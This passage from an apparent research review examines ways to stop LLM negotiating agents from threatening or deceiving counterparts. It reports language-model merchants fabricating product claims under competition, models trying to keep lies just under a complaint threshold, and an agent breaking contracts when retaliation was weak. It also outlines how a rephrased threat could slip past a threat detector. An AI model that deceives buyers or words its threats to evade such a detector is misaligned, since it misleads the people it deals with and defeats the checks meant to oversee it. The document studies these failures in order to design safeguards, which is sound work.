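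The title's advice to be selfish but wise rests mainly on what happened when the agents played one another. The ordinary payoff-trained agent scored 8.7 points against the fair agent that had practised with the imitation model, which scored 4.7. Two copies of the ordinary agent averaged 1.1 points each because they rarely reached a deal. The payoff-trained agent that had practised with a stubborn partner scored 5.7 against the ordinary agent, which scored 5.9. That test favoured it, because the ordinary agent was the partner it had trained with. But it did nearly as well against the other stubborn agent, which it had not trained with, scoring 5.5 to that agent's 5.9.

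Chawla and colleagues say that stubborn agents tend to exploit fair ones. This seems to depend on the fair agent's practice partner as well as on its reward. In completed deals with the ordinary agent, the fair agent that had practised with the imitation model averaged 4.8 points, and the one that had practised with a stubborn partner averaged 6.1. The second agent's firmness also led to more failed talks. Its averages with and without failures imply that it reached a deal in about 77% of these negotiations, while the other fair agent did so in nearly all of them.

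The agent trained against the stubborn partner learned that an unyielding demand can leave it with nothing, which should discourage ultimatums. But it learned this by giving way to a partner that never would, and an agent with that habit might also give way to threats. The trained buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* resisted sellers that insulted it, which suggests that payoff training alone can help an agent withstand pressure. However, a payoff-only reward still favours making threats if the partner gives in to them.

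Training with varied partners might produce an agent that is firm with bullies and flexible with everyone else. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* recommends training against a population of models or earlier versions of the agent, so that it doesn't learn the habits of a single opponent. Chawla and colleagues tried mixed partners and found the training unstable, possibly because their conversations were too short for the agent to tell what kind of partner it had. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) pursues the same goal with current models. It uses games, including negotiation, to train them to reach mutually beneficial results without being exploitable.

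### Earlier rewards for fairness

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) had already observed generous agents being exploited in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, where they trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. The agents exchanged strings of six ones and zeros, so they could not make threats in words. A selfish agent received whatever it earned. A prosocial agent received its earnings only if both sides came out ahead and neither could have done better without hurting the other; otherwise it scored −0.5. Both kinds of agent lost 0.5 if they failed to agree.

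When a selfish agent negotiated with a prosocial one, each trained with its own kind, the selfish agent scored 0.75 and the prosocial agent 0.44, on a scale where 1 is the best possible contract. Two selfish agents with different training agreed only 59% of the time. Against 38 people, however, prosocial agents scored 0.57 or 0.58, almost as high as the selfish agents' 0.58 or 0.61. The people scored 0.57 to 0.62 against the prosocial agents and only 0.39 to 0.44 against the selfish ones.

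Sunder and colleagues also trained a program to choose among these agents during a negotiation, and rewarded it with the sum of both sides' scores. It learned to start selfishly and become more generous. This reward works for contracts with several clauses, where some deals are better for everyone. It would be useless in a sale of rice, because the two shares add up to the same total at every price, so the program would gain nothing from a threat or any other attempt to get a better price.

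Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built a seller that aims for the midpoint between the two reservation prices. In their used-car negotiation, the seller would accept at least $12,500 and the buyer would pay up to $13,500. In 30 negotiations with people, the average gap between the two sides' gains was 30% of the surplus, compared with 61% when GPT-4 was the seller. The fairer seller also got a higher average price, $13,032 instead of $12,702, because GPT-4 conceded too much.

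Shea and Yu warn that an opponent could exploit their seller. On its last turn, the seller will drop to $100 above its limit if it has no better offer, so a buyer who knew this could wait and pay $12,600. The reward is also flawed, because a seller that couldn't reach the midpoint would score better by giving more away. The reward equals the smaller of the two sides' gains, counted as positive if the seller gets at least half of the total gain and negative if it gets less. In the rice sale, a price of $1.40 would score −0.40 and a price of $1.10 would score −0.10.

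Making an agent care about the other side can also make it more honest without improving the terms it offers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied sales in which only the expert seller knows what the customer needs. Language models induced to care about the customer were less dishonest, but the prices they set were no better. In the one-off version of the market, GPT-5.1 regularly offered deals that customers could expect to lose on.

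Any reward of this kind also leaves out the interests of people outside the negotiation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, warns that cooperation can become collusion when agents disregard others' interests. Two rice sellers trained to look after each other might agree to keep the price at $1.99.

### Letting complaints cost the seller customers

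A marketplace doesn't control how its sellers are trained, and it usually can't tell whether their claims are true. But it can make dishonesty less profitable by showing dishonest sellers to fewer buyers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system for language models that write product listings.

Each merchant in the simulation saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's real attributes, then wrote its own listing. Any attribute it added that wasn't true of the product, such as "fully waterproof", counted as a fabrication. Under competitive pressure, the models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The paper describes this as fabrication in a majority of listings, but formally measures the share of a merchant's added attributes that are false. Rewording the instruction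 six ways helped little. Only a warning about lost reputation made a large difference, and only for two of the four models.

The marketplace in the simulation never learns which claims are false. It sees the share of buyers who complain, and some of those complaints are mistaken. After each round it lowers the seller's reputation by

P = c(1 + kr) × max(0, D − t)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The remaining terms address two problems:

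- **False complaints.** The tolerance band, t, is 7.5%, somewhat above the 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. A seller with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing. One with a rate of 17.5% pays for the 10 percentage points above the band.
- **Trusted sellers.** Buyers check a highly rated seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With k at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for each excess complaint as a seller whose reputation is near zero.

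Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under this rule, 91% under a flat penalty on every complaint, and 89% when Yang and colleagues removed only the rule's tolerance band. A penalty on threats could also include a tolerance band. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of an agent's harmless messages, the developer could penalise only a rate above, say, 3%. Each score would then have to cover many negotiations, and an agent could make an occasional threat without penalty.

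Merchants can also abuse a tolerance band. A merchant who calculated perfectly could fabricate just enough to keep complaints at the limit, which would mislead about 2% of buyers. When the researchers told language models to try this, the models misjudged how much they could fabricate. They fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions, lost their reputations and misled far more buyers than the perfectly calculating merchant would have.

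### Why fabrication came back

The lower reputation protected buyers by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers, but on its own it hardly changed what the sellers wrote. Fabrication fell only when the software also added a note after any round in which a seller's score had dropped. The note told the seller to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them, but didn't mention honesty. A general note of the same length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect.

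Even this honesty was temporary. The software stopped sending the note once the merchant's reputation recovered, and the merchant resumed fabricating until its score fell again. When the software kept the note in place for the rest of the run, fabrication stayed at about 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3, the two models that fabricated most. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy similarly waited until retaliation was weak before breaking its contracts.

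Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they fabricated freely when lying had no consequences. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores of merchants in that situation never fell, so they never saw the note. When the researchers tried a version of the note that appeared every round, merchants became honest even when lying had no consequences. So the text of the note can change behaviour without any loss of sales.

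The study covers product listings without haggling, and it doesn't retrain the models. A merchant that isn't learning can respond to lost sales only if its instructions draw attention to them, so the weak effect of the penalty alone is little evidence of what would happen in training. In reinforcement learning, lost sales would directly lower the agent's score, provided the score covers many customers in a row. If the developer scored each negotiation separately, a negotiation with a threat would be credited with the full profit from it, and the lost reputation would lower the scores of later negotiations that contained no threat.

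Complaints could reveal threats sooner than they reveal false product claims, because a buyer knows at once that a seller has threatened it but may take months to discover that a jacket isn't waterproof. But a buyer can complain about a high price as easily as about a threat, so the system might punish sellers for holding firm on price. Sellers could also threaten buyers who complain.

Other simulated markets suggest that reputation works best when backed by enforcement. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers under financial pressure kept deceiving buyers when only their reputation was at stake. Adding an enforcement mechanism called a warrant brought deception close to zero when the pressure came from platform fees or money troubles. During a price war, deception was at about the same level as with reputation alone, but buyers and sellers were still better off than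 without the warrant.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 18 trading agents in which having a mediator guarantee both sides of each trade worked better than costly punishments or a court that checked complaints against public records. The paper also reports that contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation in *CoopEval* than reputation did. A marketplace could similarly hold the payment and the rice until both had arrived, so the seller couldn't threaten to keep the money and deliver nothing. The seller could still threaten to turn other stallholders against the buyer.

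### Giving threats a harmless target

The remaining approach is to accept that some counterparts will make threats and try to limit the damage when they carry them out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" a year later, and Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* sets out the conditions it has to meet.

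Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with two business rivals. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers. So Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that means nothing to Bob himself. The agent must care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

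Suppose, for illustration, that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, leaving the market would cost him $600, his agent gives in to 40% of threats, and Alice always carries out the threats it refuses. An ordinary threat then costs Bob an average of $840, which is $240 from giving in plus $600 from the advertisements. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, the average cost to Bob is only the $240 from giving in. In both cases, Alice gets her way 40% of the time and loses $100 otherwise.

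The $240 remains because a surrogate goal redirects threats without stopping them. Baumann says it won't prevent an agent from losing resources to extortion. It can even attract more extortion if the new threat is easier to make than the old one. For example, it may be legal to burn your own money but not to slander a competitor. In this example, Bob would be worse off than without the surrogate goal if it made threats more than three and a half times as common.

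The scheme also fails if Alice doesn't believe that the agent cares about burnt money, since she will then threaten the advertisements as before. She might also make both threats to increase the pressure. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if the agent cares equally about the two threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one, and they suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it hard to choose a matching surrogate.

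Surrogate goals are attractive for bargaining because the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, stresses that the agents can make the same demands as before, so a surrogate goal needn't shift bargaining power. But once a failed negotiation does Bob less harm, he may instruct his agent to demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Alice might then refuse the arrangement. DiGiovanni treats the conditions under which both sides would accept it as an open question.

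### Four ways of installing a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a dishonest company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in one version and to burn the same amount of its own money in another. A third version of each scenario contained a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

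For each scenario, the researchers asked the model for 20 decisions and recorded how often it gave in. A model that gave in to the rumours 6 times in 20 should also give in to the burning money about 6 times in 20. They tried four methods:

1. **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning** trained the model to answer the harmless threat as it had answered the harmful one.
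3. **Three separate prompts** asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals.
4. **Three prompts with a trained translator** used a fine-tuned model for the rewriting step.

Fine-tuning matched the intended responses most closely, the three-prompt method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking of the top two is uncertain because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with that model the three-prompt method produced usable answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The model often refused to rewrite the threats.

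The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, so the surrogate goal should have made no difference. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when it didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. These changes are equivalent to over-suppression, since the agent applies a response meant for threats to harmless events.

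The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus among them) are several generations old, and current ones would probably follow the single prompt better. The test was also artificially simple, because a model could only give in or refuse, while a negotiator can make a counter-offer, complain to the marketplace or buy its rice elsewhere. Some models initially refused every threat and others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions to get varied behaviour to copy. The experiment shows that an agent can respond to both threats alike, but it doesn't show that anyone would switch to the harmless one, because no scenario included a live opponent choosing what to threaten.

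### How the alternatives compare with a threat penalty

Nobody has compared these methods directly with a penalty on threats. The table gives their likely effects on an agent that bargains over prices, based on how each method works and on the experiments above.

| Method | Substitution | Over-suppression | Bargaining strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on threats | Likely if another tactic earns as much | Honest warnings that the detector flags | Falls with the loss of threats and warnings |
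| Fair reward | Little reason for it above an even split | Honest persuasion above an even split | Little changed against people, weak against some stubborn agents |
| Stubborn training partner | Any tactic that works is still rewarded | No particular statement affected | More deals, but perhaps more giving in |
| Reputation penalty | Towards tactics that buyers don't notice or report | Firm sellers, if buyers complain about prices | Falls with lost customers |
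| Surrogate goal | The other side changes the target of its threats | Responses to harmless events | Meant to stay the same |

The fair reward deals best with substitution, because the agent earns no extra reward for a lopsided price, whichever tactic it uses to get it. Many owners wouldn't want it for the same reason, since a company that deploys a seller usually hopes for more than half of the surplus and only wants the seller to get it honestly. A penalty on threats is closer to that aim, even with its imperfect detector. A stubborn training partner can be combined with either reward and is worth trying first, because it raised the deal rate from 80% to 90% without making the agent's reward depend on anyone else's outcome.

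Surrogate goals are given to the agent that receives threats, so they can't replace a penalty on the agent that makes them. Using both could create a loophole. Suppose the rice buyer's agent has a surrogate goal, and a penalty has trained the seller's agent not to threaten harm. The seller's agent could say, "Pay $1.80, or I'll burn a dollar." A detector that looks for threats of harm might pass this message, because burning a dollar wouldn't harm the buyer's owner. But the buyer's agent would treat it as seriously as a threat to turn every stallholder against its owner. A developer whose agent may meet counterparts with surrogate goals would have to include such messages in the detector's definition of a threat.
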